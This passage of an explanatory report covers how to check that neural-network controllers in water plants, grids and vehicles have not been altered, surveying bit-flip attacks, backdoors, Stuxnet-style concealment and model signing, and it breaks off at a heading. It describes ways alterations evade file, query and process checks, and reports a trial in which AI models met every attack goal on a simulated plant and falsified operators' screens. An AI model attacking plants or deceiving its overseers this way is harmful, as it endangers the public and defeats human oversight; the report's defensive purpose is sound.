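# Checking that deep-learning controllers in power grids, vehicles and industrial plants have not been altered

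## What a deep-learning controller is and what it means for it to be unaltered

A cyber-physical system is a physical process, such as a power grid, a vehicle or a water plant, that sensors measure and computers control. The computers, networks and devices that do this are called operational technology. Traditionally, they follow rules that an engineer wrote and can read, such as closing a valve when a tank passes a set level. In some places, a neural network now does part of this work. A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit past examples. The network is a deep-learning controller if its output sets or directly informs a command to physical equipment.

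Engineers usually train and approve such a network in one place and run it in another. Hoque, Riya and Sun (2023), in *Deep Learning model integrity checking mechanism using watermarking technique*, give the example of Tesla's Autopilot. A full build at that time comprised 48 networks and took about 70,000 hours of processor time, and the cars then downloaded the trained networks. A network can be changed at many points after approval, including during years of use, so somebody has to be able to show that it has not been.

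### One loop, from sensor to pump

For example, a treatment plant draws water from a river and adds a coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink. Too little coagulant leaves the water cloudy, and too much wastes the chemical and produces extra sludge. Nine instruments measure the water's pH, hardness, dissolved solids, chloramines (a disinfectant), sulfate, electrical conductivity, organic carbon, trihalomethanes (by-products of chlorination) and turbidity (cloudiness).

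Each instrument produces an electrical signal, which a formula converts into a reading. Normalisation then rescales every reading to a common range, usually 0 to 1, so that sensors with large readings do not outweigh those with small ones. The network takes the nine rescaled values and computes a single number, a dose in milligrams per litre. A local controller converts that dose into a pump speed. The pump changes the water, which changes the next readings, and the loop repeats.

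The nine inputs come from a public dataset on which Hoque and colleagues trained a network for a simpler task, predicting whether water is fit to drink. The dosing network is invented, but real plants use similar control loops. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) describes the system that Korea's public water utility has set up at 43 plants. For chemical dosing, the software takes in water temperature, pH, turbidity and conductivity, sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, predicts a dose and applies it automatically, recalculating every one to five minutes. Operators working from laboratory tests and reference tables had needed more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change. The models Shin names are decision-tree ensembles, nearest-neighbour methods and regressions, none of which is deep learning. Daejeon's city waterworks runs a similar system that sets the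 coagulant dose from turbidity, pH and temperature, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. A neural network could calculate the dose in either system without changes to the pipework.

### Where such models sit today

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance sorts examples of AI by the Purdue Model, a standard way of layering an industrial site from the field devices at the bottom to the business offices at the top. The last column below is an inference from the uses the agencies list.

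| Level | What is there | Uses of AI | Commands or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models | Neither |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Lightweight pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state | Can command |
| 2: local supervision | Control systems and operator displays for one process or line | Models that find early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators | Advises |
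| 3: site-wide supervision | Production management, databases of past readings | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators | Advises |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Language models and AI agents for workflow, analysis of exported plant data | Mostly advises |

The last column probably matters more than the first for physical risk. CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly controls equipment, a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and they recommend limiting such control where no human is in the loop.

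The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Britain's electricity system, uses a neural network called PVNet to advise its control-room staff. PVNet forecasts solar generation from satellite images and weather predictions. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026), the closing report of the project that produced PVNet, reports that over the first two stages the project's best models cut the average error of the national forecast from 650 megawatts to 190. Staff use the forecasts to decide how much energy to hold in reserve, as NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* explains. No equipment moves on the network's output alone. But solar power met 40 per cent of demand at its record peak in July 2025, so if a forecast were altered without anyone noticing, staff could be left with far too little in reserve.

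Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD (Supervised), steers the car and controls its speed using images from eight cameras, while a human driver supervises and remains responsible. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier seeking European approval, states that a neural network is at the core of the system.

Some refineries also use deep-learning controllers. A vendor's article in the trade magazine PTQ (2025) describes a deep neural network that simulates the refining process, built from a refinery's historical data, and reports more than 90 applications of the technology in the industry. In a later article, in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026* (2026), software agents work in closed loop and issue new setpoints (target values for equipment) every few minutes. Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control*, another vendor's description, has the network working through the plant's existing control system, within bounds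 that operators choose. These are sales accounts, and the number of applications should be treated with some caution, but they describe software that issues commands to the plant.

A model can move from advising to commanding without being changed. At a chemical plant in Japan, operators spent six months reviewing the valve settings that a learned controller recommended for a distillation tower and typing in the ones they accepted. Engineers then connected the controller to the valves, and it has run the tower for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which the supplier Yokogawa sponsored. PTQ's *Refining India 2025* (2025) places the controller between levels 2 and 3, above the local controllers in CISA's examples of command. It also contrasts the algorithm with deep learning, so this controller is related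 to deep-learning controllers but is not one. Connecting a neural network to a valve would also give it control without changing the model file, so comparing model files would not reveal the connection.

### What has to stay the same

The dosing network will keep behaving as it did when it was approved only if all of the following stay the same: its weights and structure, the conversion formulas and normalisation constants applied to its inputs, the alarm thresholds and limits applied to its outputs, the software that runs it, the firmware of the devices involved and the connections between them.

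A deep-learning controller is unaltered only if its weights and structure are unchanged. The structure determines the number of layers, how they connect and what function each unit applies, so the same weights in a different structure compute something else. Where a plant keeps several models, as K-water does for heavy rain, high turbidity or algae, the rule that assigns incoming water to a model must also be unchanged.

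The conversion formulas are easy to forget. Neji, Fourati and Chaari Fourati (2026) built a small water-monitoring station and published the formula that converts its probe's voltage to a value for dissolved solids in *AquaSense-ICS*. The formula halves the voltage and divides it by 1 + 0.02 × (T − 25), where T is the temperature in degrees Celsius. They had no thermometer in the water, so T is the air temperature. If the air is at 35 degrees and the water at 25, the result is a sixth too low. They also never calibrated the probe, and its values run from 0.007 to 1.196 in no particular unit. Applying the usual threshold of 300 parts per million to these values would grade every sample as excellent.

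Runtime software can affect a controller's results, even though the program only multiplies and adds. NESO's project team found that results differed between a local machine with several processors and a cloud machine with one, and recommends keeping package versions identical on both. A leap year also broke small pieces of the team's code. Firmware, the software built into a device, runs at a lower level. The network may set the correct dose, but the pump's firmware determines how fast the motor turns to deliver it.

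One number shows why the weights are not enough. The public water dataset has turbidity values from 1.45 to 6.739, according to Relangi, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Data driven water quality assessment using machine learning and synthetic data generation*. They normalise by the min–max rule:

scaled value = (reading − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

A reading of 5 becomes (5 − 1.45) / (6.739 − 1.45) = 0.67. Suppose that, with the other eight readings held constant, the trained network raises the dose linearly from 10 milligrams per litre at a scaled turbidity of 0 to 50 at a scaled turbidity of 1. It then sets a dose of 10 + 40 × 0.67, or about 37 milligrams per litre. If someone moves the decimal point in the stored maximum, changing it from 6.739 to 67.39, the same reading becomes 3.55 / 65.94 = 0.054, and the dose drops to about 12, a third of what it was. The network's weights are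 unchanged, and the scaled value looks normal because the original constants would produce 0.054 for fairly clear water with a turbidity of 1.73. The nine sensors have eighteen such constants in total.

### Integrity and its neighbours

A deployed controller has integrity if every item on the list above matches the approved version, or differs from it only through changes that an authorised person has approved. An integrity check is any procedure that tests for this. CISA and its partners count integrity, confidentiality and availability among the properties that make up security, and reserve the word "safety" for protection against physical harm.

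The definition needs an exception for authorised changes because deployed models usually change. Hoque and colleagues observe that a model in service keeps training on new data. Without the exception, every such model would count as altered after its first update.

Integrity is easy to confuse with other properties, such as accuracy, which is how often the outputs are right. An unaltered network can be mediocre. The fit-to-drink network of Hoque and colleagues was right on 69 per cent of samples at best, and a program that always answered "unfit" would be right on 61 per cent, because 1,998 of the dataset's 3,276 samples are unfit to drink. Conversely, an engineer who retrains the network without telling anyone may well make it more accurate, but still breaks its integrity.

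Robustness is sound behaviour on odd or degraded inputs. In March 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, upgraded an investigation of Tesla's system after identifying nine incidents in poor visibility, one of them fatal. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the concern that the system fails to detect glare and airborne obscurants that degrade its cameras, or to warn the driver of them. The concern is with the software as Tesla supplied it, so the software in every one of those cars could be unaltered. Conversely, a tampered dosing network might handle a noisy sensor as well as the approved network did and still underdose every day.

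Whether the sensors are accurate is a separate question from whether the network has been altered. If an attacker replays yesterday's turbidity readings, an unaltered network computes the correct dose for those readings, but that dose is wrong for today's water. A network can also be altered while its sensors remain accurate. Neji and colleagues label attacks on the data, accidental sensor faults and water quality separately in their dataset, and none of these labels concerns the model.

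Formal verification proves mathematically that a model's behaviour has some property, for instance that no combination of scaled inputs between 0 and 1 can produce a dose above 60 milligrams per litre. The proof covers only the network that the engineers analysed, so it no longer applies if someone replaces the weights. A controller can also be altered and still have the proven property. The one with the misplaced decimal point stays within the limit, since 12 is less than 60.

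### A photograph, a row of readings, and drift

A data distribution describes how often each combination of input values occurs. Hoque and colleagues point out that all images share a fixed range of values, from 0 to 255 for every colour channel of every pixel, whereas plant sensors share no fixed range. The table shows the nine readings as Relangi and colleagues report them. The units are from *A Machine Learning-Based Water Potability Prediction Model*, with one correction. That paper gives a limit of 80 parts per million for trihalomethanes, almost certainly a slip for parts per billion, since the US limit in drinking water is 80 parts per billion.

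| Reading | Unit | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pH | none | 0 | 6.74 | 14 |
| Hardness | mg/L | 47.4 | 197 | 323 |
| Dissolved solids | ppm | 321 | 20,934 | 61,227 |
| Chloramines | ppm | 0.35 | 7.13 | 13.1 |
| Sulfate | mg/L | 129 | 319 | 481 |
| Conductivity | µS/cm | 181 | 422 | 753 |
| Organic carbon | ppm | 2.2 | 14.2 | 28.3 |
| Trihalomethanes | ppb | 0.74 | 65.4 | 124 |
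| Turbidity | NTU | 1.45 | 3.96 | 6.74 |

Normalisation gives all nine columns the same range, so a scaled row superficially resembles a row of pixels. The values are still unevenly distributed within that range. For instance, half of all the hardness readings fall within about a seventh of it.

The columns also depend on one another. Dissolved salts carry electric current, so solids and conductivity should rise together. In another of the datasets that Relangi and colleagues use, average solids are about half of average conductivity. In the table above, solids are about fifty times conductivity. River water would not produce that ratio, so the dataset is useful for illustrating ranges but is a poor guide to chemistry.

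The order of sensor readings also matters, unlike that of unrelated photographs, because readings taken a second or two apart are nearly identical. Neji and colleagues measured how much ignoring this can mislead. When they shuffled the rows before dividing them into training and test data, and computed the labels from the inputs, a standard model scored 0.9998 out of 1. When they split the data by date and stopped using the computed labels, no model classified attacks better than simply labelling everything "normal", which scores 0.465.

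Drift is a change over time in the data distribution, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Muddier water in a wet autumn is drift of the first kind. Switching to a weaker coagulant causes the second kind, because the same readings then call for a larger dose. The Japanese distillation tower went through seasonal temperature swings of about 40°C in its first year under automatic control. CISA and its partners list drift among the risks of AI in operational technology because a model loses accuracy on data unlike its training data. Drift changes what a controller does without altering any part of it, which complicates every check based on behaviour.

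Staff may also have a good reason to alter a part. If the turbidity meter reads 9 after a storm, the stored constants convert that to 1.43, well outside the range on which the network was trained. An engineer might reasonably raise the stored maximum from 6.739 to 10. Unless the engineer also retrains the network, the dose for an ordinary reading of 5 then falls from 37 to about 27 milligrams per litre. On disk, this edit and the misplaced decimal point are the same kind of change to the same number, and only a record of who approved it can tell them apart.

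## Deciding which alterations a check must catch

No single check finds every unapproved alteration, so the plant has to decide which ones its checks must catch, and a record of approvals does not settle that. The choice depends mostly on how much harm an alteration could do and whether operators would notice it without a check. Staff will notice a coagulant pump that runs at full speed all night, but they may not notice a dose that is a third too low on days when the water is muddy, so a check is more useful for catching the low dose.

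### From a replaced file to a single bit

The table lists the main alterations, roughly from largest to smallest. Its judgements are inferences from how plants obtain and run their models.

| Alteration | What changes | Who could cause it | Where in the model's life | What an operator would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced file | Potentially every weight, and the structure | Supplier, installer, intruder | Supplier, transfer, storage, update | Often a sudden jump in outputs; little if the new file is an older approved version |
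| Unauthorised retraining | Most weights, slightly | Engineer, supplier, software that keeps learning | Supplier, update | A gradual shift, perhaps an improvement |
| Backdoor | Anything from one bit to most weights | Supplier, contractor, intruder | Any stage | Nothing until the trigger appears |
| Silent compression | Nearly every weight, slightly | Hosting provider | Storage, update | Very small differences, perhaps faster answers |
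| Changed normalisation constants | No weights | Engineer, sensor technician, intruder | Storage, memory, update | Plausible outputs that are wrong |
| Accidental bit flips | One or a few bits | Radiation, low voltage, failing memory | Storage, memory | Usually nothing, occasionally absurd outputs or a crash |
| Deliberate bit flips | A few chosen bits | Intruder, or another user of the same computer | Memory | A collapse in accuracy, or nothing if the flips plant a backdoor |

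A backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave only on inputs that contain a chosen trigger. In a photograph, the trigger could be a small coloured patch. In the dosing network, it could be a combination of pH and conductivity that occurs in the river on a few days a year. If the supplier put the backdoor in before approval, the reference model (the approved copy, kept in a trusted place) contains it too, so no comparison between the reference model and the deployed model can reveal it.

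The number of changed weights is a poor guide to harm. For example, a hosting provider, the company whose computers run the model, can compress the model to save memory by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The usual method divides the largest weight in a layer by 127 to get a step size, then rounds every weight to a whole number of steps. If the largest weight is 1.27, the step is 0.01, and a weight of 0.8437 becomes 0.84. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, compressed image classifiers this way without retraining them. The rounding changed nearly every weight, but the classifiers lost almost no accuracy.

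By the definition of integrity, a check should raise an alarm if a model has been compressed without approval. A plant that expects compression can avoid such alarms by testing and approving the compressed version and making it the reference model, so that any later difference is unexpected.

### How few bits are enough

The same 2019 paper is better known for the opposite result, that a tiny change did great harm. Its main example was ResNet-18, an image classifier whose compressed weights occupy 93 million bits. In simulation, flipping 13 chosen bits (changing each from 0 to 1 or back) cut the network's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, from 69.8 per cent to 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by only 0.6 per cent.

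The effect of flipping a bit depends partly on the bit's position. An 8-bit weight is a whole number between −128 and 127. Flipping its lowest bit turns 20 into 21, while flipping its highest bit turns 20 into −108. Uncompressed weights are more vulnerable because they use floating point, which stores a number as a sign, a power of two (the exponent) and a fraction. In the 16-bit version, flipping the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into 49,152. Rakin and colleagues found that one such flip in a randomly picked weight could disable an uncompressed ResNet-18. Compression may therefore make a network less vulnerable to stray flips.

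The damage from a bit flip also depends on which weight it hits. *SANAI* (2026) scored every weight of a ResNet-18 trained on small images by how much damage flipping its bits could do, and found the damage concentrated in the top 1 per cent of weights.

Later work needed fewer flips and less knowledge of the model. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, flipped only sign bits, which determine whether a weight is positive or negative. Flipping two of them removed 99.8 per cent of the accuracy of ResNet-50, a larger classifier, and choosing them required no training data. Two flips also took a language model with 30 billion weights from 78 per cent to zero on a reasoning test. But in many of the 48 image classifiers examined, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did no consistent harm. A network that has tolerated random flips for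 years can therefore still fail when an attacker chooses which bits to flip.

These experiments changed the stored numbers directly, but in *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) flipped bits in the memory of a real graphics processor, the type of chip that runs most neural networks. They used Rowhammer, an effect in which heavy use of one part of a memory chip disturbs the bits beside it. They flipped only eight bits on an NVIDIA A6000, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 per cent. The processor's error correction was off. Error correction stores extra bits so that the memory can repair one flipped bit in a small group and detect two, and NVIDIA recommended turning it on.

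That advice now looks insufficient. In *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA GPU models with error correction off. With error correction on, an A6000 crashed about once an hour from errors it could detect but not repair, and some triple flips went undetected. The team used such errors to take control of the whole machine. They did not alter a neural network, but an intruder with that much control could write any weights.

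Both attacks require the attacker to run programs on the same graphics processor as the victim. This is realistic when several customers share a rented cloud processor, but much less realistic on a dedicated computer in a locked control room, where an intruder would first need a way in. These tests used workstation cards. NVIDIA's guidance on the attack also addresses its system-on-chip products, which put a processor and its supporting parts on one chip, according to a notice from the research-computing consortium OSG (2026).

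Accidental flips are a smaller worry for any one plant. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites Meta's record of training a language model on 16,384 H100 processors for 54 days, during which uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the job 72 times, or about once per processor every 34 years. That count includes only errors that the hardware detected, not silent ones. Small controllers without error correction could also have more errors than data-centre hardware.

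Bit flips can alter the program as well as the weights. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) took a widely used mathematics library and reversed, one at a time, each of the 154,554 points where its code chooses between two paths. Reversing 85 of them lowered the accuracy of ResNet-50, another 148 made the program crash or hang, and the rest made no difference. The weights were still correct in those 85 cases, so a check of the weights alone would have missed the change. Yan and colleagues also distinguish attacks that ruin a model's accuracy in general from attacks that produce chosen errors on chosen inputs. The second group includes backdoors, and *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* (2026) cites two papers from 2025 on planting one with a single flipped bit.

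### Networks that read sensors

Nearly all of these results concern photographs, and the measure of harm is the share of photographs that the network labels correctly. Plant operators would instead want to know how far an alteration moves the dose, and for how long.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, come closer to that. They altered the network that openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, uses to estimate the lane, the vehicle ahead and the car's own path from camera, radar and GPS data. Other software turns those estimates into steering and speed commands. The team ran the whole control loop in a driving simulator, with the car starting at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. In each altered run, they flipped two bits of the network's weights.

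| Bits flipped | When | Left the lane | Came too close to the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1% of runs | 0% |
| Two at random | At a dangerous moment | 1% | 0.5% |
| Two chosen | At a random moment | 68% | 31% |
| Two chosen | At a dangerous moment | 76% | 42% |

In the last row, 61 per cent of runs ended in a side collision and 24.5 per cent in a forward one. As with photographs, chosen bit flips did great harm while random ones did almost nothing, this time in a network that helps steer a vehicle. Timing also mattered, though less than the choice of bits. The hazard arrived 3.6 seconds after the flip on average, so a check that runs once an hour would usually be too late to prevent it.

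Zhao and colleagues also note that their network differs from a classifier because its last layers produce physical quantities, such as distance and speed, and nothing later in the network masks an error in them. A classifier picks the category with the highest score, so a small change in the scores often leaves its answer unchanged. But if an alteration moves the dosing network's output from 37 to 33 milligrams per litre, the pump slows down accordingly.

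A plant usually limits its outputs. Suppose the local controller rejects any dose above 60 milligrams per litre. A greatly enlarged weight would then tend to hold the dose at 60 or at zero, and operators would see a flat line on the trend display within hours. The bit flips with the most dramatic effects in experiments may therefore be the easiest for operators to notice. Moderate errors are harder to notice because they stay within the limits and look like normal responses to changes in the water.

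The size of those moderate errors is unknown because none of the experiments above altered a network that reads a row of plant measurements such as pH, turbidity and conductivity. Such networks can be far smaller than ResNet-18, so each weight may affect the output more, but the experiments did not test this. The figure of 13 bits in 93 million is therefore not a reliable estimate for a dosing network.

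### What has happened in real plants

Stuxnet, a computer worm that came to light in 2010, altered the programs of industrial controllers at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, one version recorded normal operation for about 13 days. It then drove the motors to 1,410 hertz, above their normal range of 807 to 1,210, and returned them to normal. About 27 days later, it slowed them to 2 hertz before raising them to 1,064.

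Stuxnet's concealment of its alterations bears more directly on integrity checks. The malware replaced the software component that engineers' computers used to communicate with the controller. The replacement returned a clean copy when an engineer read the program back and infected any new program an engineer loaded, so reinstalling the approved version restored the alteration. Stuxnet also sent recordings of earlier, normal motor speeds to the operators' displays. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, traces an earlier version back to at least 2007. That version closed valves on the centrifuges while feeding the controller recorded sensor signals. Comparing files and monitoring process data would both have missed the alterations if they relied on the infected computers.

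SentinelLABS's *fast16* (2026) describes a second case, sabotage software from about 2005 that corrupted engineering calculations. It altered the calculation programs as the computer read them from disk into memory, but left the stored files unchanged. Anyone who examined the disk on a clean machine would have found the programs intact. Repeating a calculation on an uninfected computer would have exposed the sabotage, and SentinelLABS believes fast16 spread to other computers on the same network so that they would give the same wrong answer.

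Symantec's *Fast16* identified the targets as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that simulate crashes and explosions. The tampering began only when a simulation involved high explosives and the density of the simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium reaches only when compressed in an implosion weapon. It then gradually reduced some pressure values towards 1 per cent of their true size. A car maker running crash tests on the same infected computer would have got correct results. The tampering was effectively a backdoor, and test inputs that resemble ordinary work would have missed it because they would never have met the condition that triggered it.

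Most recent intrusions are cruder. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* summarises about forty incidents that the security company Kaspersky collected for the second quarter of 2026. At an Israeli food producer, an intruder took manual control of refrigeration valves, and liquid carbon dioxide destroyed the compressors. In the United States, CISA and its partners have been tracking a group that copied project files from controllers and changed the values on operators' screens. According to the article, such attacks remain rare because few intruders understand the machinery.

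That obstacle may be shrinking. In October 2026, Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reported a trial in which AI models met all eight attack goals on a laboratory copy of a manufacturing plant. One model found that it could command every programmable controller it had identified and falsify the operators' screens. Humans had to approve any physical action. The article also reported real disruption over the preceding six months at water utilities in at least seven US states and at a British gas-turbine plant, none of it publicly attributed to AI.

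The number of cyberattacks with physical effects is still small. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites the security vendor Waterfall's count of 57 worldwide in 2025. It also cites another vendor, Dragos, which has seen several groups enter engineering workstations and study how control loops work. Those workstations are a likely place to find a model's files and normalisation constants.

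None of these accounts, from Stuxnet to the reports of 2026, describes a tampered neural controller. Researchers have shown in laboratories and simulators that a few altered weights can ruin a network, but the evidence that someone will alter a controller and hide the change comes from plants with conventional controllers. López-Morales, Rubio-Medrano and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, counted 119 published methods of attacking programmable logic controllers, each from work that included a test on at least one such controller. An intruder who wants to disturb a plant therefore has easier options than altering its neural network. Still, the lack of a public case is only weakly reassuring. The main program of fast16 sat in a public malware collection for nearly a decade before anyone published an analysis, and a plant that never compares its network with the approved one would have no tampering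 to report even if it had occurred.

### Matching the check to the access

The alterations a checker can catch depend first on which parts of the system it can access. A utility that runs the dosing network on its own server can examine the network's file and the server's memory. If a hosting provider runs the network, the utility may only be able to send inputs and read the outputs. If the network is inside a sealed vendor product, the utility may not be able to do even that, leaving only the plant's record of readings, doses and water quality to check.

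A checker with more access to the controller can check it more exactly. Comparing files or memory can reveal a single changed bit, even if the checker doesn't know what the bit does. Comparing outputs reveals only changes that affect those outputs, and the comparison must allow for harmless differences between computers. Process data allow an even less exact check, because the weather and the sensors also affect them.

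At every level, the evidence must also reach the checker by a route that the intruder does not control, as Stuxnet and fast16 show. For a file, this could mean reading the disk on a separate computer. For process data, it could mean using a turbidity meter that does not report through the same network. The table assumes that such a route exists and that the reference model was sound when the plant approved it.

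| What the checker can reach | Check that this permits | Alterations that the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| The stored file | Compare its hash (a short value that changes if any bit of the file changes) and its signature with those of the approved version | Bit flips and other changes in memory after loading; constants, thresholds or software kept in files outside the comparison |
| The memory of the running controller | Recompute check values over the weights at intervals, or have the device send evidence of what it is running | Changes that come and go between two checks; altered program code or constants outside the checked area |
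| Queries only | Send test queries and compare the answers with the reference model's, or read a watermark (a secret pattern of responses put into the model beforehand) | Backdoors whose trigger no query carries; changes too small to exceed the tolerance, such as light compression; altered constants, if the queries enter after normalisation |
| Process data only | Watch readings, commands and physical results for departures from the expected pattern | Errors that stay within normal variation or resemble drift; backdoors that have not yet been triggered; alterations that have not yet affected a command |

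## Recording, signing and updating the approved model

To check a controller's stored files exactly, a utility must be able to read them and must have a record of what it approved. Making that record is mostly routine. Engineers list every part of the approved system, hash each part and sign the list. They check the signature whenever they install the model, have the controller check it every time it starts, and keep a copy of everything offline. This works well for a model that stays the same but becomes difficult when the model is supposed to change.

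### Listing and hashing the parts

A manifest for a model is usually a list of file paths, each with the file's hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes. The manifest for the dosing network has to cover every part that must stay the same, including the normalisation constants.

| Part | What the manifest should list |
|---|---|
| Weights and structure | The model file or files |
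| Conversion formulas | The code or settings for each of the nine instruments |
| Normalisation | One file holding the eighteen constants |
| Limits and alarm thresholds | A settings file exported from the local controller |
| Runtime software | Every installed package, or an image of the whole disk |
| Firmware | The supplier's file for each device, with its version number |
| Connections | An export of the table that links each network output to a pump or valve |

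Some of these parts do not exist as files until an engineer exports them, which makes them easy to leave out.

SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of the bits in the hash, so comparing hashes doesn't show how large a change was or whether it matters. If an engineer saves the turbidity maximum as 6.7390 instead of 6.739, the dose stays the same but the hash changes. The plant therefore needs a fixed format for its settings files and should leave logs and timestamps out of them. Otherwise harmless changes will set off alarms, and staff will learn to ignore the check.

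### What a hash and a signature prove

A matching hash proves that a file has not changed since the hash was computed. This is little help if the manifest is in the same folder as the model, because an intruder who replaces the weights can compute the new hash and write it into the manifest, and the check will still pass.

A digital signature closes this gap with a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key, which nobody else has, to compute a signature from the manifest. Anyone with the matching public key can check whether the signature belongs to that exact manifest. The intruder can still compute new hashes, but cannot produce a valid signature for them without the private key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes one signature that covers the entire manifest, so removing an entry also makes the check fail.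 The signature is a separate file, so signing does not change the model.

NERC's *Software Integrity & Authenticity*, guidance for North American grid companies, distinguishes integrity from authenticity, meaning that software comes from a legitimate source. A signature supports both if the checker has the right public key. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* tells users to download the model, the signature and the public certificate (a file containing the public key), all from NVIDIA's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three. A plant would do better to obtain the certificate once, confirm it with the supplier through a separate channel, and keep it.

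Neither a hash nor a signature proves that the approved model was good. In *Signing the Future* (2026), published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the foundation's AI working group, points out that nobody can tell from a model's weights whether it is malicious. He mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' work by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved state from which training later resumed. If the team had signed the finished model, the signature would still have been valid. A signature would also be valid if a supplier planted a backdoor before signing the model.

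A valid signature can also belong to the wrong person. Security researchers have uploaded malicious models to the sharing site Hugging Face under the name of Meta's Llama, to show that a name does not prove where a model came from. They could have signed those models with their own keys, so the checker has to specify whose signature to accept.

A model's signature remains valid after the model is replaced. Suppose the plant switched to a weaker coagulant and retrained its network. If an intruder reinstalls the previous version, it will pass the signature check and the plant will underdose. The manifest therefore needs a version number, and the controller must refuse any number lower than the current one. The manifest should also name the plant and the device, because a utility with dozens of plants may have dozens of properly signed models, each suitable for only one site.

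A controller installed today may still be checking signatures in the 2040s, when a quantum computer might be able to forge the types now in common use, so it needs quantum-resistant signatures. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that on 3 December 2026 the US standards agency NIST called for critical systems to switch first.

### Who signs models today

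OpenSSF released the first version of its signing software in April 2025 and published the format as a specification two months later. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and models, has been working with the OpenSSF project on a system in which Kaggle's upload software signs each model and its servers check the signature.

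The format lets a company sign with its existing certificates, a bare key pair or Sigstore, which OpenSSF recommends. Sigstore gives signers a short-lived key after they prove their identity, so they have no long-term key to lose. A plant without an internet connection may find it simpler to keep a private key on a USB security key in a safe. The software has supported USB security keys since version 1.1.

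The tools are still new, and the first release caused compatibility problems for early adopters who had started using a trial format. Plant operators who expect to check the same model in fifteen years should therefore store a working copy of the checking program with the model.

Someone could also alter a model file after an engineer has downloaded and verified it but before the controller loads it. Maruseac hopes that PyTorch and JAX, two programs that run neural networks, will one day verify a model's signature before loading it and stop if the check fails. As of July 2026 neither did this, so either program would load an altered file unless the plant had added its own check.

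The adopters that OpenSSF and NVIDIA name are model catalogues, not makers of plant controllers. Even if a supplier signed its model, the signature would not cover the plant's own normalisation constants or limits. The utility should therefore verify the supplier's signature, add its own files, and sign a second manifest for the whole system to record the plant's approval.

### Installation, start-up and old controllers

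At installation, an engineer copies the files to a computer outside the control network, verifies the signature there, and then transfers them. The engineer should then read the files back and hash them again, even if the download was encrypted. Sharif notes in an internet draft, an individual proposal with no formal standing, that encryption in transit does not protect a file after it arrives.

At start-up, a modern device can check itself in stages. Code that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the chip verifies the program that loads the operating system. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the software that runs the network, which verifies the manifest and every file it lists. If any check fails, the next stage does not run. The last stage should read each file into memory once, hash that copy and then use it, because an intruder could swap a file on disk between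 hashing and a second read.

Many old controllers cannot do this because they lack fixed code to start the chain, lack a protected place for a public key, or run firmware that the owner cannot change. CISA and its partners note that many sites depend on older equipment with limited computing power. In *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the US energy regulator FERC recalls that it allowed legal exceptions for the power grid in 2008 so that companies would not have to scrap long-lived equipment early.

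An old controller can usually still compute a checksum, a short value similar to a hash but much weaker. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one random corruption in four billion, so it is good at detecting failing memory. But an intruder can change the program and then adjust four other bytes until the checksum matches the original.

The old device often does not run the neural network, though. In the dosing example, the network runs on a separate computer, and the old controller only turns the dose into a pump speed. That computer can run the full start-up check on the network, its constants and its runtime software. For the old controller, engineers can read back the program and its limits on a schedule and compare them with the manifest. They should do this from a clean computer, because an infected one can return a false copy, as happened with Stuxnet. If the controller has a switch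 that blocks program changes, keeping it locked also helps.

A start-up check also cannot detect changes in memory that occur after the controller starts. A pump controller may go a year without restarting, so it needs checks while it is running.

Staff should keep the reference model on storage with no network connection, together with everything else on the manifest, because the weights alone are not enough to rebuild the dosing system. CISA and its partners advise operators to maintain a known good state and a backup from which to restore it. Staff should occasionally restore the copy on a test computer, because an untested backup may not work. They should store the private key elsewhere, since someone who obtained both the key and the copy could alter the reference model and sign the result.

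### What re-hashing costs

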